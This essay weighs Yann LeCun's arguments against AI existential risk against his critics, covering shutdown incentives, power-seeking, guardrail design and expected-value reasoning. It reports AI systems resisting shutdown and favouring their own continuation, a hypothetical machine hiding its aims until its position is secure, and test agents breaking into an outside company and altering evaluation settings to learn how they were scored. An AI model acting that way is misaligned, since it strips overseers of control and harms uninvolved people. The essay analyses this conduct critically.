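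Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot believes that its owner will try to switch it off only when finishing the task would do harm worth −30 points. Disabling the switch now gives it 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 points, and leaving it alone still gives 8. The robot therefore lets the owner decide, even without a list of forbidden tricks. But it needs roughly correct beliefs about why people switch machines off, and its objective has to count the harm.

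LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means to other goals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? Orangutans show that a fairly intelligent creature can live without seeking power, so engineers may be able to build a machine that does the same. But orangutans don't plan years ahead, and planning ahead makes power useful for other purposes.

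Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. A failure rate of one in a thousand would be excellent for a robot that fetches coffee, but it may be far too high if failure means extinction.

### Possible or likely?

The German writer Karl von Wendt answered the "apex species" post in his essay *The Game of Dominance* (2023). The players in his game are any agents with different goals. They may do anything they are capable of, and whoever gets closest to its goal wins. He accepts LeCun's point that intelligence is not everything, because money, connections, ruthlessness and even good looks also help people win. But machines have other advantages, such as speed, memory and the ability to copy themselves. Von Wendt thinks a machine's best strategy might be to hide that it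 is playing. It could cooperate until its position was secure, and be so useful that people willingly handed it more and more decisions. He notes that dictators have often started out as loyal subordinates.

Von Wendt is persuasive about the staff comparison, since subordinates would behave well whether or not they wanted control. His claim that any difference in goals leads to a contest without rules is less persuasive, because companies and their customers have different goals and mostly trade with each other. Von Wendt assumes that people and machines will come into serious conflict, while LeCun assumes they won't.

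The best defense of LeCun in the online discussions of his views came from a commenter who accepted both of Bostrom's theses but denied that they make catastrophe likely. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with many futures, including ones where rogue AI never becomes a problem. Most possible minds may care nothing for people, but engineers don't pick a mind at random. The commenter also drew on the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who points out that a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. If an agent has a thousand options and a bias makes one of them five times as likely as the average, the agent still has only a half-percent chance of choosing it.

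Another participant conceded that the orthogonality thesis does not by itself imply extinction, but cited Russell's remark that designers often leave something they care about out of the objective, and the system then pushes that thing to an extreme. Engineers can make this mistake even though they don't choose objectives at random. For example, a machine told to minimize a factory's costs, with no instructions about safety, will spend nothing on safety.

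The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes the skeptical case more carefully in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires a third, much stronger claim, that machines will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it. He adds that language models understand morality quite well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

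A model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act, and a machine can understand human values without sharing them. Thorstad's point about competing goals is better. It works like LeCun's penalty, except that the machine learns to care about people and nobody has to list the forbidden acts. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he compares such a machine to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He writes that the dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". The comparison is fair, although people bred dogs for thousands of years to behave this way, and dogs are less intelligent than their owners.

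These arguments are a good answer to anyone who thinks Bostrom's theses prove that disaster is coming. They help LeCun less. He told TIME that the idea of an existential risk is "preposterous", which is true only if the probability is tiny, and these arguments show only that nobody has established that it is large.

Tests of real models now provide some evidence. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models favored keeping themselves over better replacements. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind blamed unclear instructions for this kind of shutdown resistance in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), but Schlatter and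 colleagues saw it in some models even after explicitly telling them not to interfere.

Tests on today's models may also miss the most important case, an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis by asking what an agent would do if its final goals were a matter of chance. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever the goals, but often we can't tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants it for. For example, whether a fortune is more useful than an army depends on the purpose. The thesis better predicts the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of near-total power, because that much power would help with practically any goal. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves,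 since giving machines the right goals may turn out to be easy. But LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain, so he can't dismiss agents with that much power as a remote possibility.

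## Is making intelligent machines safe an ordinary engineering problem?

LeCun said in June 2023 that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", much like making turbojets safe. He made this argument, his best-known on the subject, in an interview with Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator of the Munk Debates in Toronto, before a debate on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Nobody could have explained how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, because nobody had built one. LeCun thinks people who can't imagine a safe superhuman AI are in the same position, because nobody has invented its design yet.

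LeCun expects developers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people and make them smarter step by step. He expects them to run these systems in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and switch them off when necessary. If a safe version proves impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it". As precedents, he cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, which he said people dropped because they were too dangerous.

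Aviation shows how well this method can work. In 1954 two planes of the first jet airliner model, the Comet, broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and tested a whole fuselage in a water tank until it cracked. They found metal fatigue, which later designers allowed for. But engineers could learn from these crashes because the crashes killed only the people on board. A fuselage also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, while a capable machine might recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

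In a statement reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023), LeCun conceded that small mistakes with AI could injure people, as mistakes with cars and planes did, but said they "will not wipe out humanity". That claim is in dispute, and the comparison with aviation can't settle it because no plane crash could have killed everyone.

Project Orion is a poor precedent for developers stopping voluntarily. Nuclear explosions were supposed to propel its rocket, but a 1963 treaty banned them in the atmosphere and in space, and the project ended soon afterwards. Companies that have spent billions on AI also have much more reason to continue than anyone had to build a nuclear car.

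In the debate, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 percent disagreed. Afterwards, 64 percent still agreed and 36 percent disagreed, according to a tally in the comments on von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). The organizers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists LeCun's side as the winner by a three-point swing. That victory is very thin, especially since the voting system failed at the end and people voted later by email.

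LeCun told the audience that the risk was negligible, about as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping us out. *Munk Debate on AI*, a set of notes on the event, records Bengio's reply that LeCun had been proposing solutions to the safety problem, "Which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed." LeCun can say without contradiction that the risk is small because engineers will deal with it. Engineers have made flying safe too, but only because thousands of people treat a crash as a serious possibility in their daily work.

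### What would the guardrails say?

LeCun set out the design for his proposed solution, which he calls objective-driven AI, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The machine has a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which scores each predicted outcome. The machine then carries out the plan with the lowest total score. Part of the score comes from the task, and part comes from permanent guardrails that neither learning nor a user's instructions can remove.

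Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot carrying scissors gives a route right past a child 2 penalty points for time and a longer route 5. A guardrail that adds 50 points for bringing sharp objects near people raises the short route's total to 52, so the robot takes the longer one. Such a guardrail gives the robot an advantage over language models, which learn good behavior from examples and may not apply it in a new situation. In a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun described the systems he wants as safe by design rather than by fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to correct a model's behavior. But the guardrail works only if the robot notices the child and the designers anticipated the danger of scissors.

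In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write the permanent costs. LeCun's paper suggests drives resembling hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each of these would give the machine a reason to seek control, through instrumental convergence. For example, a robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from the charger. Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks a machine may need curiosity to work at all.

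The paper also suggests kinder drives, such as feeling good when people nearby are happy. Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer would build this drive. People could label videos by how happy the humans in them seem, and a neural network could learn to predict the labels. The robot would then look for situations that the network scores highly. These might include a ward full of people on heroin drips, thanking the robot, or a film doctored to get a high score. Testing would catch some of these errors, but a machine that searches enormous numbers of plans for the best score will tend to find errors that nobody tested for.

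One commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would probably work from the robot's internal picture of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that the network might then make mistakes less often, but people would have to label the machine's own concepts, which they may not understand.

Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would write the costs, so LeCun may have something better in mind, but he doesn't seem to have published it in reply, and Byrnes has since written that LeCun never responded. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's design that might meet the objection. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested letting the machine's world model change slowly enough for people to keep track of it, perhaps with little change in any five-year period. That could help, though few companies would want to sell a machine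 that learned so slowly. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes still describes the safe use of such systems as an open problem.

Byrnes works on the problem full time and doesn't think it is hopeless. He points out that human brains sometimes produce kind people. He wants designers to solve it before they build the rest of the machine, because otherwise they could learn how to make a capable, callous machine without knowing how to make a kind one. LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution but had not built it, "So we don't know if it works." Moments later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

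Guardrails written in ordinary language have the weakness that Russell saw in fixed objectives. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) compares a machine that can't easily reach its goal within the rules to a company whose lawyers look for readings of the law that permit what legislators meant to forbid. Legislators can close a loophole after a company finds it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence.

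LeCun's design, objective-driven AI, also differs from the machines people use. In 2023 he told Griffiths that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. Language models now run most of the leading AI agents. Even if objective-driven AI would be perfectly safe, that doesn't make these agents safe.

### Police, armies and corporate law

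When Perrigo asked in 2024 what would happen if somebody deliberately built an AI to dominate, LeCun replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He said smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, as police and armies deal with violent people. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. "And that's going well?" Perrigo asked. LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

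Perrigo made the stronger argument in this exchange. American police manage despite widespread gun ownership partly because a gun can kill only a limited number of people, and LeCun's reply doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would be similarly limited. LeCun had told Griffiths that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, and that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. Those are real advantages, but LeCun's plan also depends on somebody having built a powerful AI that is reliably good, and if Byrnes is right, nobody yet knows how to do that.

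LeCun ended by telling Perrigo that there are millions of ways to build AI badly, and that the question is whether there is a way to get it right. An inventor needs to find only one safe design, but the rest of us also need everyone else who builds a powerful AI to use that design.

In April 2023 LeCun had suggested another kind of control while arguing on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superhuman machines to kill everyone. LeCun argued that people already know how to set objectives for superhuman entities, since corporate law does this for companies. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence doesn't add up well across people. He wasn't sure that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann.

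Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win against a team of thousands of people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong players, supports Yudkowsky's argument. A company can do far more than one person, but it relies on human brains, and its employees can refuse orders or talk to the police. Even so, the law has sometimes been slow to control companies. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India for decades before the British government took over.

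LeCun accused Yudkowsky of hurting people by scaremongering, and Yudkowsky answered that a senior Facebook employee was badly placed to complain about teenage depression. Neither accusation bears on the size of the risk. Around the same time, LeCun wrote that, at worst, people would fail to find a safe design and wouldn't deploy the machines. He left out the possibility that a company deploys a machine it wrongly believes is safe.

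### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also got into the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

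LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents involving AI agents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

Much of this is fair. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents wanted to rule anybody, and a better sandbox would have kept them in. Nobody died, and engineers can learn from a failure like this one. But Russell's coffee robot didn't want to rule either. A few days earlier, Ma (2026) had quoted Hinton in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* as saying that the main concern of these systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and that they may derive subgoals that harm people along the way. That description fits the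 agents well, since they wanted a good score and attacked an uninvolved company to find out about the scoring. Bengio had also warned two years earlier that machines might tamper with whatever measures their success.

So LeCun and Hinton can agree about what the agents did. LeCun blames the sandbox, but in 2023 sandboxing was part of his reason for expecting development to be safe. He also told Griffiths that year that dangerous machines would not come about by default, "just because we are careless". By his own account, one of the richest AI companies in the world has now been careless with this safeguard. That should make people less confident that developers will take the precautions he expects, even if each precaution is easy.

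### Clever enough to take control?

LeCun went further in Seoul on 12 October 2026, calling AI development safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports his remarks in a Korean article whose title translates as *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*. LeCun said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduces knowledge people have already built up. He argued that it will improve gradually, in one field after another, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is more than he allowed in 2023. However, an agent can do harm without giving a dangerous answer, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

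He is surely right that no AI could take control of the world today. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) also gives some support to his view that current models are limited. They still make many mistakes on questions that people find easy, mostly because they misread images. But the two fields he exempted are important. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 on an AI-generated proof that settled how fast computers can multiply very large matrices, a question mathematicians had worked on for decades. And software runs banks, hospitals and power grids.

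AI models have not improved very gradually at breaking into computers either. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and the institute mistakenly gave the models some extra access. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

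The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan shares LeCun's skepticism. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", and he attributed much of the alarm to naive 25-year-olds who do no engineering. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". That may be true of some of them, but not of Hinton or Bengio, and LeCun has his own AI company to promote.

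Their warnings grew more urgent that November. CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* on the 24th. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, told the same audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, he worries about training that rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people. Experts disagree too much for us to determine the probability from their opinions. But Christiano has described a way for things to go wrong, and the agents in July behaved much as he would expect.

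### Benefits, risk and the option of waiting

Two estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of about ten million. In the Munk Debate, Tegmark put the risk in LeCun's asteroid comparison at about one in 100 million. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

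As in the first section, the expected value of building superhuman AI is (1 − p) × G − p × L, where p is the probability of catastrophe, G is the gain and L is the loss. With invented values of 100 for G and 10,000 for L, building is worth almost 100 points if p is one in 100 million, but 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −910 points if p is 10 percent.

Suppose LeCun persuades everybody that AI will do twice as much good as they thought, so that G is 200. At 10 percent the result is still −820. G would have to be about eleven times its original size to break even.

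People can also wait to build. Bengio accepts that AI may bring enormous benefits, but he thinks it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later if the extra time goes into controlling the risks. Suppose p is 0.5 percent. Building now is worth 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = 49.5 points, so it is better than never building. If a delay reduces the gain by 5 points but halves the risk, building later is worth 0.9975 × 95 − 0.0025 × 10,000, or about 70 points, which makes waiting the best of the three options.

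The 5 points represent real losses, including people who die of diseases that AI would have cured sooner. If LeCun's estimate of the risk is right, a delay gains almost nothing, and his opposition to slowing down makes sense. A delay is also wasted if it doesn't make AI safer, for example because careful companies stop and careless ones catch up.

Bengio argues that governments need years, sometimes decades, to write laws and treaties, so a delay would at least give them time. LeCun thinks nobody can make a machine safe before inventing it, which suggests that engineers would learn little from a delay. Byrnes, however, has described a problem that researchers can work on now without building anything more powerful.
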